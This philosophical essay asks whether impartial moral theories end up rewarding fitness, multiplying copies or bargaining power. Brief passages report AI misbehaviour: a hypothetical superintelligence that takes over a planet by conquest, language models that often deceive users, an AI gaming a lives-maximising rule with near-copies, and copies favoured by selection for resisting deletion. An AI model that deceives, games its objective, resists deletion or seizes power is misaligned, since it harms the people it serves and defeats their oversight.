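2. The case for "good" is hard to make. Where everyone openly endorsed stealing, they would have to spend heavily on guarding their supplies, and long-term plans would keep failing. The exceptions are contrived, such as a society in which nobody has any separate plans.
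3. The difference between the two cases is easy to notice.
4. Respondents expect each other to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious guess, and the expectation reinforces itself.
5. "Bad" is therefore the answer to C(Q).

Only the first two steps are about stealing. The others are about guessing what others will say, and they would work equally well for any question where one answer had a simpler argument behind it. They make the guess more certain but add no new reason to think that stealing is wrong. Critch accepts much of this. He responds to the complaint that his definition already contains the conclusion by saying that the starting argument has to be simple for the rest to work, and that the interesting part is the gain in confidence about the Schelling answer.

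He uses the same method to argue that mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good. He suspects that punishing men for loving other men is Schelling-bad, but this is harder to show because the argument would have to use ideas about sex and maleness that many civilizations may lack.

Simple arguments can also mislead. Suppose 10% of G says "good" for a simple reason, 20% says "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% says "good" for a reason too complicated for humans to follow. Humans would see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good". They would guess wrong if the rest of G can follow the complicated reason. Critch notes that more successful civilizations may be better at understanding norms, which would favour "good" here and give success another way to affect the answer.

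### Insiders, outsiders and coding agents

One reader objected that Critch's question treats stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders as the same thing. A civilization that happily robs its neighbours could agree that "stealing is bad" is the winning answer, but find the question unnatural. If the question were split in two, the winning answers might be that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

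Critch agreed that splitting questions up is important, but he rejected the second answer. He argued that groups are themselves members of something larger, which can flourish through trade or be ruined by infighting, so stealing between groups is ordinary stealing on a larger scale. He allowed that if the question were which kind of stealing is better, the cosmic answer might be stealing from outsiders. The reader found the argument from scale plausible, but pointed out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, which makes conflict between nations harder to escape than conflict between people.

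Critch's reply works only if a civilization belongs to a larger group that would suffer from its habits. Two hostile kingdoms, for example, share a continent and would both gain from peace. But a civilization that has absorbed all its neighbours and cannot reach anyone else belongs to no such group.

Another objection came from Wei Dai, who doubted that every civilization would have much use for the concept of stealing. Dai regularly shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their computing resources, which could be described as killing and stealing. Dai's example is a hypothetical civilization made up only of such agents, all aligned with one central superintelligence that would have taken over the planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. This civilization might think that stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or the issue might never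 arise. Dai concluded that "stealing is bad" depends on conditions that needn't hold everywhere, such as a civilization's members having different values.

Critch answered by asking how often Dai intervenes. If Dai redirects a program after more than half of the small pieces of text it produces, it is odd to call the program an agent in its own right. It looks more like part of a larger agent, and moving resources within one agent isn't theft. Critch added that he had been working on a mathematical account of the boundaries between agents and their surroundings. He picked "stealing" because it was the English word for taking things across those boundaries, not because humans worry about it.

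This deals with the agents inside Dai's civilization, but not with the conquests that built it, which crossed the kind of boundaries Critch means. Still, even a conquering civilization could work out what a more divided one would say about theft, which is all the game requires. Dai's objection therefore weakens the idea that anti-stealing norms are common in the universe more than it weakens Critch's claim about the Schelling answer. It also shows that the argument depends heavily on who is in G, since the first step would be much weaker if most of G's members belonged to civilizations like Dai's.

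### The largest coalition

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, runs a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. In an interview, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he says Critch's views on these matters are the closest to his own. But he drops Critch's main caution and holds that what the minds converge on really is what is ethical.

The theory rests on unusual metaphysics. According to davidad, every logically consistent universe exists, but some have more "reality-juice" than others, meaning roughly that they make up more of what exists. A universe gains reality-juice when minds in other universes simulate it. Those minds cannot communicate, so they choose what to simulate by a policy they can expect others to arrive at too. Minds that follow this policy add to one another's reality-juice. He believes there is a largest coalition of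 such minds, and that the ethical ways of being are the ones it likes to simulate and embody.

From this he infers four features of the Good:

- It must be fairly easy to work out, as focal points generally are.
- It must benefit some without making anyone worse off (a Pareto improvement), because nobody can send an army into a universe they can't reach.
- It must welcome diversity, since a coalition open to more kinds of mind can draw on more worlds.
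- It must bring information together, because there is no point in simulating a world if the result doesn't depend on what happens there.

For example, aliens who simulated Earth might discover whole forms of art that their own senses would never have suggested to them.

This is very different from utilitarianism, which davidad strongly rejects along with most forms of consequentialism. He thinks optimising any single measure of how well the world is going is essentially "the root of all evil". He expects independent minds to agree on non-coercion and on valuing many cultures, but probably not on "one human, one vote", because it is hard to say in general where one individual ends and another begins.

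That is a reasonable doubt about measuring a coalition by its number of members, but it leaves "largest" without an obvious meaning. The natural alternative within the theory is to measure the amount of reality-juice the members have or can give. A mind that can run a billion simulations would then seem to matter more than one that can run ten. A comment published with the interview calls the theory "only a promissory note" and asks whether the largest coalition has a robust definition and whether it is compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

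### Alfour's case against

Gabriel Alfour, who works on projects to slow AI development, challenged this optimism in a debate with davidad, in *Dialogue*. They argued over whether there is a "natural abstraction" of Good, a concept that very different minds would arrive at. davidad thinks there is, and that recent language models have begun to grasp it, although they still often deceive their users. Alfour thinks no human or machine has found one. He thinks people reason tolerably about moral questions close to everyday experience but badly about all others.

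Alfour's main argument is that people should consider situations that differ from reality by "one or two knobs", because further out they have too little to check their ideas against. Their conclusions then depend on which explanations they happened to think of and what they are inclined to count as evidence. Alfour has met many communists and libertarians who sincerely promise to change their minds if the evidence goes against them, but evidence that clear rarely turns up. In reply, davidad predicted that minds committed to exploring would eventually reach the same conclusions, though he conceded that this might not happen on a human scale. Alfour's warning applies strongly to a coalition of simulators across all possible universes, which differs from anything people have observed in far more than one or two ways.

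They also disagreed about what the history of ethics shows. davidad compared morality to computing integrals, where one simple concept lies behind many different techniques. Mathematicians could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour answered that if morality were like this, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions by now. When davidad suggested the rights to life and property as examples, Alfour objected that these come with so many qualifications that people evidently don't understand them. He said progress would include reliable ways to solve coordination problems and widely accepted answers to old disputes such as abortion and euthanasia.

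The comparison with integrals shows that people can use a concept long before they can state it, but not that ethics contains such a concept. The lack of agreement so far fits Alfour's view at least as well. But his tests are demanding, because moral truth could exist and still be difficult to find, or people could know it and ignore it.

### Survival of the fittest at one remove

Survival affects Critch's answers in two ways. First, it affects whose views count, because extinct civilizations contribute few members to G and large ones contribute many. Critch acknowledges that very large civilizations affect the answer disproportionately. Second, the background knowledge that makes one answer stand out is about what helps civilizations last.

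The guessing game also magnifies whatever majority there is. In generation 7 of the earlier example, replicators make up 56% of the population, so 56% say yes if everyone gives a sincere view on whether the open field should be used for replication. If everyone instead knows the numbers and tries to match the most common answer, the gardeners will also say yes, and the vote may be close to unanimous. In generation 0, the same game would have produced a nearly unanimous vote for the garden, even though nobody learned anything about gardens between then and generation 7.

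However, under Critch's scale-invariant norms, the way a civilization won can still be wrong, whereas Hanson's "might" spreads the morals of whoever wins. Critch considers the worry that aggressive civilizations might come to dominate the population by conquest. He answers that invasion is still Schelling-bad, for the same reasons as theft, even if it happens often and sometimes benefits the invader. So if the replicators seized a garden that the gardeners had already planted, the cosmic answer would be that this was wrong, however many replicators there were. But this argument doesn't protect the open field, because it belongs to no one.

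The number of conquerors in G is uncertain. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) reviews an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that selection favours expansion, since even in a peaceful civilization a splinter group may eventually launch its own colonies. Others reply that distance and limited resources would stop rapid growth. The essay also distinguishes norms, which rest on mutual expectations and restraint, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. The guessing game does not make this distinction by itself, since people in a country ruled by fear can easily guess the official answer. The cosmic version partly avoids this problem because its respondents don't know who rules where.

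A better test is a case where something cruel helps civilizations grow at every scale. One reader raised such a case with Critch, suggesting that it is Schelling-good to exclude powerless sentient beings from moral concern and exploit them without limit. Critch didn't think so. He said sentient beings would want a sort of cosmic insurance in case they became powerless themselves, so they would favour a norm of mercy and expect others to favour it too. He was less sure of this than of the answer about stealing. The reader replied that many sentient creatures on Earth have no powerful defenders, and that the first powerful aliens humans meet will probably be even more expansionist than humans are.

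The insurance argument has some force, since a civilization that farms animals might one day meet something as far above it as it is above chickens. But the largest civilizations have the least to fear from such a meeting, and they count the most. The argument also makes mercy depend on the risk of needing it. If that risk disappeared, the Schelling answer might change, even though the animals' suffering would be just as bad. Someone who used Schelling-goodness as the standard of good would therefore face a weighting collapse, at least on questions where growth and decency conflict. Critch doesn't use it that way, so this objection doesn't apply to his claim.

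A related proposal defers more openly to power. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that humans may have moral reason to respect the norms of whichever beings' preferences dominate at the largest scale. He lists several ways such beings might allocate votes, including one per person, one per unit of energy, and more for the more powerful. He argues that humans ought not to insist on the scheme that seems fairest to them if the cosmic order is different. One of his reasons is an analogy with a shared sleeping compartment, where a passenger should respect the others' wish to keep the window open even if he is strong enough to shut it. This is a good reason to consider other people's wishes, but it applies equally when the others are weak, so it doesn't support giving more weight to the wishes of the powerful.

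The coalition view of davidad comes closest to definitional collapse. He holds that a way of being is ethical because it has more reality-juice, which it gets by being selected by other minds. This is very nearly fitness as defined earlier, with simulation in place of reproduction. Non-coercion is meant to keep the result benign, but the argument for it covers only universes that cannot reach each other. A coalition member could have taken its computers by conquest in its own universe, and would then be able to offer more simulations.

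He likens the coalition to the old "link farms", groups of websites that linked to one another to climb Google's rankings. People could call link farms cheating because they had an idea of a useful page that did not depend on its rank. Critics of the largest coalition need a similarly independent idea of what is good, but davidad says his theory has "no bottom", so it does not supply one.

Critch's method may lead people back to their own standards. One reader suggested that if the cosmic population were asked whether to follow one's own sense of morality or the cosmic Schelling answer, the winning answer would be one's own morality, because the argument for it is simpler. The reader also wanted to act on their own morality, all things considered. Critch called this pretty reasonable and argued only that the cosmic answer should be among the things considered.

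## Counting every agent equally when agents can multiply

Most impartial theories don't ask what a population would agree on. They add up how well its members' lives go. Total utilitarianism, the simplest of them, gives an outcome X the value

V(X) = Σ uᵢ, summed over every individual i in N(X),

where uᵢ is the lifetime well-being of individual i and N(X) is the set of everyone who ever lives if X comes about. The formula doesn't settle who belongs to N(X). Births, wars and prices do that, so the set is partly a product of competition even though the rule for adding it up is not.

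A vote counts only the people who exist when it takes place. A total utilitarian can avoid this limit by comparing a future full of copies with a future without them before any copies exist, but the comparison often favours the future with copies.

### Three ways of adding up

In a hypothetical colony of 1,000 settlers, each has a lifetime well-being of 50, where zero marks a life only just worth living. A company wants to run a conscious computer program there, starting with ten copies and doubling the number ten times to reach 10,240. The copies would use so much of the colony's power that each settler's well-being would fall to 20.

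Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about populations of different sizes, gives formulas for the main candidates. With n for the number of individuals and m for their average well-being, they are:

- total view: n × m
- average view: m
- critical-level view: n × (m − α), where α is a fixed level that a new life must exceed to make the world better

The table sets α at 10 and tries three levels of well-being for the copies.

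| Outcome | Total | Average | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 50,000 | 50.0 | 40,000 |
| Copies at 5 | 71,200 | 6.3 | −41,200 |
| Copies at 15 | 173,600 | 15.4 | 61,200 |
| Copies at 60 | 634,400 | 56.4 | 522,000 |

The total view favours the project even if the copies have a well-being of only 5. The critical-level view favours it at 15, and the average view only at 60. Each view sets a threshold for the copies' well-being, which is 0 on the total view, 10 on the critical-level view and 50 on the average view. The copies must exceed it by enough to make up for the settlers' loss. The settlers lose 30,000 between them, or 2.93 for each copy, so a copy's well-being has to exceed 2.93, 12.93 or 52.93 respectively. After ten more doublings there would be over ten million copies, and the same loss would come to 0.003 per copy. The answer would then depend almost entirely on whether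 the copies' well-being exceeds 0, 10 or 50.

On the average view, the well-being a new person needs in order to improve things also changes. Adding one person with well-being w to n people with average m changes the average by (w − m)/(n + 1), so the existing average acts as the critical level. Once there are 10,240 copies at 5, the average is 6.3, and another copy at 7 would be an improvement, though it would have made things worse before the copying began. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view when the population that nobody's choices affect is large enough, and they argue that real background populations may be that large. Averaging therefore protects the settlers only if a larger, worse-off population doesn't already exist.

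A fixed bar of 10 doesn't have this defect, but any bar above zero has another. Even if the copies did the settlers no harm, adding 10,240 of them at 5 would lower the average from 50 to 9, whereas adding 100 miserable people at −50 would lower it only to 40.9. On the average view, adding the miserable people is therefore better. The critical-level view gives the same ranking, because the contented copies subtract 51,200 from the total and the miserable people subtract 6,000. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Greaves points out that it gets worse as the critical level rises.

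### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view avoids that result but faces a famous problem, the Repugnant Conclusion. Derek Parfit's original statement of it, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. On the settlers' scale, ten billion people at 50 have a total well-being of 500 billion, and more than a trillion people at 0.5 would have a higher total. The critical-level view implies a milder version, in which lives in the larger population are all barely above α.

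Competition may push in the same direction. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if companies keep making digital minds for as long as each one covers its costs, wages could fall towards the cost of running the hardware. That would produce a vast population at subsistence, which may well be better on the total view than a small and comfortable one. This is about as close as total utilitarianism comes to endorsing the survival of the fittest. The two can still favour different outcomes, because low wages don't have to mean low well-being, and well-being can fall below zero. If the workers' lives were worse than nothing, each new copy would make the world worse on the total view, however competitive it was.

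A post on the blog Crooked Timber, *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that Parfit's argument depends on situations that no actual political community could face. That objection is fair for human populations, which take generations to grow, but weaker for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital populations could grow as much in part of a human lifetime as human populations do in centuries, as long as somebody kept building the hardware.

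### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick's 1974 objection to utilitarianism involves one being instead of many. A "utility monster" gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. The Crooked Timber post answers that taking from a trillionaire to help a hundred other people would increase total utility. That is true because extra money does little for someone who is already rich, but Nozick stipulates that the monster still gains more than others lose, however much it already has.

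Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. He thought that millions of lives would raise the same problem and are easy to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom combine the two ideas in the "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways a digital mind might become one. Besides copying itself, it might need less energy than a human. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year.

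Another of the nine depends on how evolution shaped pleasure and pain. A fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, but no single meal can improve them nearly as much. So evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers could build minds without this imbalance.

Shulman and Bostrom think that once such beings exist, and if everybody complies, simple utilitarianism directly implies that humans should hand over all their resources and die out if they are no longer useful. Less demanding principles cause trouble too. For example, a universal basic income shared equally with a fast-growing digital population would soon fall below what a human needs to live.

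*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this conflates copying oneself quickly with being good at turning resources into one's own well-being. The objection is correct. The distinction makes a large difference to any theory that discounts copies, but none to the total view, which treats a thousand units of well-being in one life as equally good as one unit in each of a thousand lives.

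One way to resist is to deny that creating happy beings is good at all. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On this view, the settlers could refuse the company permission, since the copies would harm them and nobody has a claim to be created. But this argument works only before the copies exist. Afterwards, the copies are people whose happiness matters too, and they outnumber the settlers ten to one. Taken strictly, the slogan also gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of generations not yet born.

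Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian should consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world much richer. The compromise is attractive, but the reasons for it, such as moral uncertainty and the wish to avoid conflict, come from outside the total view, so anyone certain of that view would still want the super-beneficiaries to have the last 0.01%.

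### What the winners want, and what does them good

None of these sums defines well-being. The winners of competition make up the population being counted, and if well-being consists in getting what one wants, their wants also determine what counts as well-being. They could not determine this under a fixed standard such as pleasure.

A fixed standard still favours the beings that produce the most well-being from a given amount of resources, but these beings may not be fit at all. A blissful mind that did no work and never copied itself would soon disappear in open competition, yet a total hedonist, who wants as much pleasure as possible, would give it the colony's power station. Natural selection is a poor way to produce pleasure. As Shulman and Bostrom note, humans evolved to feel pleasure sparingly, where it helped their ancestors reproduce, and boredom and tolerance limit it further.

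If hedonists ran the colony, the beings most capable of pleasure would receive the most power and could make the most copies of themselves. They would become the fittest beings there, along with any that were good at faking pleasure. In a weighting collapse, the theory favours beings because they are fit. Here the causation would run the other way, though that may be little comfort to the settlers.

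Preference theories are easier to exploit, because preferences can be very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only wish is for there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, and others count only preferences that the individual endorses. Engineers could probably satisfy either rule by giving a digital mind ordinary human wishes for friendship and knowledge, and a virtual world where fulfilling them takes almost no resources.

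The strength of a preference also has no natural unit. In standard decision theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so we can't tell from agents' choices whether one wants something more than another does. A theorist can instead give every agent equal weight, but then a digital thermostat may count as much as a person.

### Finding preferences in a grid of cells

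Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes clear how much a preference utilitarian has to specify. His model world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Nothing in the grid marks some patterns as agents. Oesterheld therefore considers every pattern s on any finite set of cells, and uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely it is that the pattern has some goal u:

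P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would have put that pattern there. P(u) is how plausible the goal is before seeing the pattern, which Oesterheld suggests setting higher for goals with short descriptions. P(s) is the overall probability of the pattern. A pattern gets a high score for a goal if it promotes the goal unusually well. Few things score highly for wanting disorder, because disorder increases whether they are there or not. A pattern that promotes nothing in particular should mostly score for "don't care" goals, which rank all histories equally and so don't affect any comparison.

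The value of a whole history h is then

V(h) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s at time i) × u(h),

summed over all time steps, all patterns present at each step, and all possible goals. This avoids having to draw a line between agents and mere objects. But the physics of the grid doesn't supply the probabilities. Oesterheld calls the priors ultimately subjective, and two people who chose different ones could look at the same grid and disagree about which history was better. He also sets aside the problem of scale, since u and 2u describe the same preferences but the second counts double in the sum.

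The first two sums introduce competition. A pattern contributes a term at every time step at which it exists, and so does each of its copies. Other things being equal, a pattern that lasts twice as long or has twice as many copies gets twice the weight, so weight in this formula follows fitness almost automatically.

The priors can reduce the weight of each pattern but can't limit how many there are. If each thermostat had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting warmth, a billion thermostats would carry as much weight as a million creatures that certainly wanted cold, provided their utilities were on the same scale. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

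### Whether a copy counts again

Perhaps the mistake is to count copies separately. A participant in the online discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* distinguishes two reasons not to. Two identical minds might share a single experience, or they might have two experiences that together are worth less than twice as much as one. Bostrom's 2006 paper *Quantity of experience* rejects the first idea. It argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, because otherwise there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain.

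Preference theories could also count an interest shared by copies only once. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that the content of an interest determines which interest it is, so two copies with the same commitments have the same interests. If both want a cathedral finished, there is one project to care about, and deleting one copy need not harm it. This would remove much of the advantage of copying. The paper accepts that the argument fails if well-being depends on experience, and that an agent may be committed to the survival of its own copy. Selection would probably favour that commitment, since copies that resist deletion tend to last longer.

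Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, examines the value of copies through a thought experiment. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and terminally ill, and there is just time to scan their brains. Programmers can then run N emulations of Alice's life, all exactly alike, or one emulation each of N different people. Each emulation has a rich simulated world, and none knows about the others or affects anything outside. If value simply adds up, both options are worth N lives, and copying Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions against this:

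- replication inferiority: N copies of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives
- replication futility: they are worth no more than one

Futility would save the settlers, because 10,240 copies of the same life at 5 would add only 5 to the total, while the settlers would lose 30,000. But the company could then change the shade of one pixel in each copy's vision and claim 10,240 different lives. Kent foresees that an artificial intelligence instructed to maximise the number of lives, ignoring exact duplicates, would probably turn to small and easy variations on a single life. The trick resembles a false-name attack, in which one participant gains by posing as several.

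Kent therefore argues that any discount must also cover near-copies. Briefly seeing a different shade of red would hardly change the value of a life, so it can't make a duplicate that would otherwise add no value count as a full extra life. The rule needs a measure of the distance between lives, and a value for each group of lives that depends on those distances. Kent doesn't supply either, and he worries that someone could use such a measure to argue that the members of a disfavoured group are all alike and so count for less. He suggests that a sensible measure would treat any two people now alive as infinitely far apart. This is a good safeguard, but it is impartial only if digital minds that differ from one another as much as humans do get the same treatment.

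Discounting copies does not solve the problem of Nozick's utility monster. Kent thinks that, if anything, it slightly strengthens the case for feeding the monster, because humans resemble one another and the monster is unique.

### The saturation view

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, supplies the kind of formula Kent was looking for. MacAskill, who is developing the theory with Christian Tarsney, compares two futures with equally large populations. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but most theories imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off would be an improvement, since it benefits some and harms nobody. The well-being levels would then be the same as in Homogeneity,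 so a theory that ranks futures only by their well-being levels must rank Homogeneity above the original Variety.

To escape this, MacAskill lets value depend on the type of experience as well as the level of well-being. That gives up some impartiality. If Ann's experiences are of a rarer type than Ben's, it may now matter whether Ann has a well-being level of 5 and Ben 2, or the reverse. The theory still doesn't single out any particular person, and the value stays the same if Ann and Ben swap their whole lives instead of just their levels.

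The theory places all possible types of experience on a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds intensity to its own location and those nearby. The value at each location rises steeply with intensity at first, then levels off. In MacAskill's toy example, the landscape is a three-by-three grid and a cell with intensity x has value x/(x + 1). An experience at the middle of one side spreads its well-being equally over six cells, so copies of it with a combined well-being of W are worth 6W/(W + 6). That is 3 when W is 6, about 5.5 when W is 60, and about 5.9 when W is 600. The total stays below 6 however many copies are added, while a varied population can approach 9.

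In a follow-up also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill explains that a slightly altered copy adds about as much as an exact one, whether that is a lot or a little. The company would therefore gain almost nothing by changing a pixel in each copy.

The larger group can still win if only one group can receive the energy. Suppose a supply of energy gives one unit of well-being to each being that receives it, and that settlers and copies are different enough to occupy separate cells. On the saturation view, giving all the energy to the settlers is worth 1,000/1,001, or 0.9990, and giving it all to the copies is worth 0.9999, so the copies barely win. Supplying half of each group is worth 1.998, about twice as much as either. On the total view, the same three options are worth 1,000, 10,240 and 5,620. Both views rank giving all the energy to the copies above giving it all to the settlers,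 but only the saturation view ranks sharing highest.

This happens only if the curve flattens early. MacAskill prefers a curve that stays nearly straight until the number of similar experiences is enormous, so that in normal circumstances one person's happiness doesn't matter less because other people have felt much the same. In one of his examples, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get more than halfway to the maximum. Ten copies would have to double 117 times to reach that number. The company plans only ten doublings, so with this curve the settlers would fare about as badly as on the total view.

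Even with an early curve, the theory gives more weight to any group that can spread across the landscape. A lineage that designed thousands of very different descendants would count for more than an equally happy lineage of copies, and the ability to diversify is often an evolutionary advantage too. MacAskill can reply that the distances on the landscape are themselves value judgements, which should recognise only variety worth having. That would exclude variety produced just to gain weight, but the exclusion would come mostly from those judgements rather than from the rest of the theory. He uses the same freedom to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, by assuming that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the landscape. A commenter on a forum post introducing *The Saturation View* called this assumption an ad hoc patch and suggested that barely good lives might be just as varied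 as excellent ones.

*The Reified Referent*, another forum post, argues against valuing variety. Two people sit in sealed rooms and never learn of each other. In one world both eat a wonderful meal, and in the other, one of them has an equally enjoyable foot massage instead. The saturation view ranks the second world higher, though neither person is better off. MacAskill accepts that the improvement is in the pattern and not in anybody's life. He argues that most people wouldn't want to relive their single best moment forever, even without boredom, and that an impartial observer should feel the same about the universe. The analogy is suggestive, but someone who chooses a varied life will live it herself, and nobody lives through the whole universe. However, the post's argument would also rule out caring about inequality between the two rooms.

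MacAskill regards suffering as the most serious problem for his view. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, more of an already common type of suffering does little further harm. In a growing lineage of miserable workers, each new copy would then matter less than the last. If he instead let suffering add up without limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain paradise.

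## Agreements that reward bargaining power

A theory that adds up well-being needs a way to compare different beings' well-being, and its verdicts can change when some of the beings multiply. Some philosophers hope to avoid both problems by deriving morality from agreement. On this approach, the right rules are the ones everybody would accept because everybody gains from them, and nobody has to work out whose gain is larger. People bargain over terms they will have to live with, whereas in Critch's account of Schelling goodness they only guess what others will say.

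*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) distinguishes two traditions that base morality on agreement. The tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes treats morality as cooperation between self-interested people for mutual advantage, while in the one that goes back to Immanuel Kant, the parties respect each other as equals. The Hobbesian tradition is more vulnerable to weighting collapse, because anyone who can do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms.

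### The Nash bargaining solution

How well each party can hold out depends on the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the bargain that two rational people would reach. If A gets x and B gets y, and their fallbacks are a and b, they will choose the possible outcome that maximises

(x − a) × (y − b),

the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The rule must not waste anything that one party could have at no cost to the other. It must treat parties in identical positions identically. Changing the units that measure either party's utility must make no difference, and neither must removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway.

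Suppose A and B can share 100 units if they agree, and each values every additional unit equally. If A would get a units and B would get b units without an agreement, the product of their gains from agreeing is largest when A's share is x = 50 + (a − b)/2.

| A's position | A's fallback | B's fallback | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to fall back on | 0 | 0 | 50/50 |
| Can secure 40 alone | 40 | 0 | 70/30 |
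| Can also impose a loss of 20 on B | 40 | −20 | 80/20 |

A gains half a unit for each unit that A's own fallback rises or B's falls. A therefore benefits as much from hurting B as from becoming more self-sufficient. Threatening B can benefit A even if carrying out the threat would lower A's own fallback by 10 units, because A's share would still rise from 70 to 75. If B believes the threat and gives in, A never loses the 10 units.

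Poverty weakens a bargainer too. Suppose neither party has anything to fall back on, but B is poor and the first few units matter most to B, so B's utility is the square root of the units received. Maximising x × √y gives A about 67 units and B about 33, because losing the deal would hurt B more.

A side also gains by adding parties, if each new party can veto the agreement. With three parties and no fallbacks, the product of their shares is largest when each gets a third, so if one of the three is a copy of A, A and its copy together get two thirds.

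The formula contains no names, and if A and B exchanged positions, they would exchange shares. It therefore passes the swap test, even though the shares closely follow bargaining power. That is acceptable in a prediction of what hard bargainers will do, but it is a problem when a moral theory treats the predicted outcome as fair.

### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known modern attempt to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He argued that it is rational to accept some moral constraints, because people who keep their agreements with others who will do the same get opportunities to cooperate that people who cheat whenever it benefits them will lose. He called those who accept such constraints constrained maximisers.

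Gauthier's rule for choosing the terms is to make the largest concession as small as possible, where a party's concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up. When A can secure 40 alone, A and B could each gain at most 60 from an agreement. At 70/30, each gives up 30 of that 60. Nash's formula gives the same split, so Gauthier's rule by itself doesn't help the weaker party. Any protection has to come from limits on what counts as a fallback.

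Gauthier rejected two ways of setting the fallbacks. The economist James Buchanan started from whatever people would end up with in anarchy. The economist John Harsanyi used a threat point, where each side has chosen the threat that most improves its terms. Gauthier instead adapted a condition from John Locke, which he called the proviso. It bars people from bettering themselves by worsening the situation of others. One person worsens another's situation if the other would have fared better in the first person's absence.

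Gauthier illustrated the problem with a story about masters and slaves. The masters notice that whips and guards are expensive, and propose to end the beatings if the slaves go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off than under slavery. But once the beatings stop, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's summary, in which someone who seizes the products of another's labour and then offers a deal will get the reply "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply".

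In the example with 100 units, the proviso rules out A's threat to impose a loss of 20 on B, because the threat would leave B worse off than if A weren't there. The split goes back from 80/20 to 70/30. The proviso also applies to past gains. If 15 of A's 40 units came from raiding B, the correct fallbacks are 25 for A and 15 for B, and the split is 55/45.

But the proviso rules out only threats to do harm, so people can still threaten to walk away. Suppose the owner of the only boat on a lake finds a swimmer drowning. The swimmer would have been no better off if the owner had stayed at home, so the owner doesn't violate the proviso by refusing to help without a large payment. The proviso also doesn't affect whatever part of A's 40 units comes from talent, strength or a lucky find, so competition over those things still influences what people owe each other.

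In *Right Constraints?*, Lehning quotes Gauthier's view that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Lehning points out that rights are therefore the basis of the agreement in Gauthier's theory, not a product of it. This makes the theory fairer, but it also means that the most important protection for the weak must come from outside the bargain.

Gauthier answers that self-interest also supports the proviso, since people won't willingly keep agreements that rest on robbery. This works as long as the strong need willing partners, but a ruler who can watch everyone and punish every lapse needs them much less. Gauthier accepted that the proviso is rational only for people who expect to benefit from cooperating. In the earlier example, the replicators have a reason not to seize the gardeners' land until they learn to do without the gardeners' skills,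 which is when the gardeners most need protection.

### Beings with nothing to offer

If A can produce all 100 units alone, Nash's formula gives A everything, because cooperating with B creates no gain to share. A gets this result without threatening B or taking anything from B.

Gauthier held that "morality requires a context of mutual benefit", as Le Pargneux reports. He accepted that such a morality excludes animals and people born with disabilities so severe that they cannot contribute. Many readers consider this a decisive objection to his theory.

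A common reply is that contributors care about some of those who can't contribute, and will insist on terms that protect them, as parents will for their babies. People who can work may also want insurance in case they become disabled. These replies cover many cases, but Tomasik's objection to weights based on bargaining leverage still applies to the rest. A stray dog that nobody likes gets nothing. An abandoned baby might get something if the others expect her to be useful later, but that is not why people think it wrong to let her starve.

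In a text published by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that a contract for mutual advantage among similarly placed parties can't adequately account for global justice, because nations are not similarly placed. She starts instead from what all human beings need for a fully human life, and says that people cooperate out of fellowship as well as for advantage. On this view, a person's entitlements don't depend on what they can offer. But it requires a judgement about what a good human life contains, the sort that Hobbesian theories were meant to avoid.

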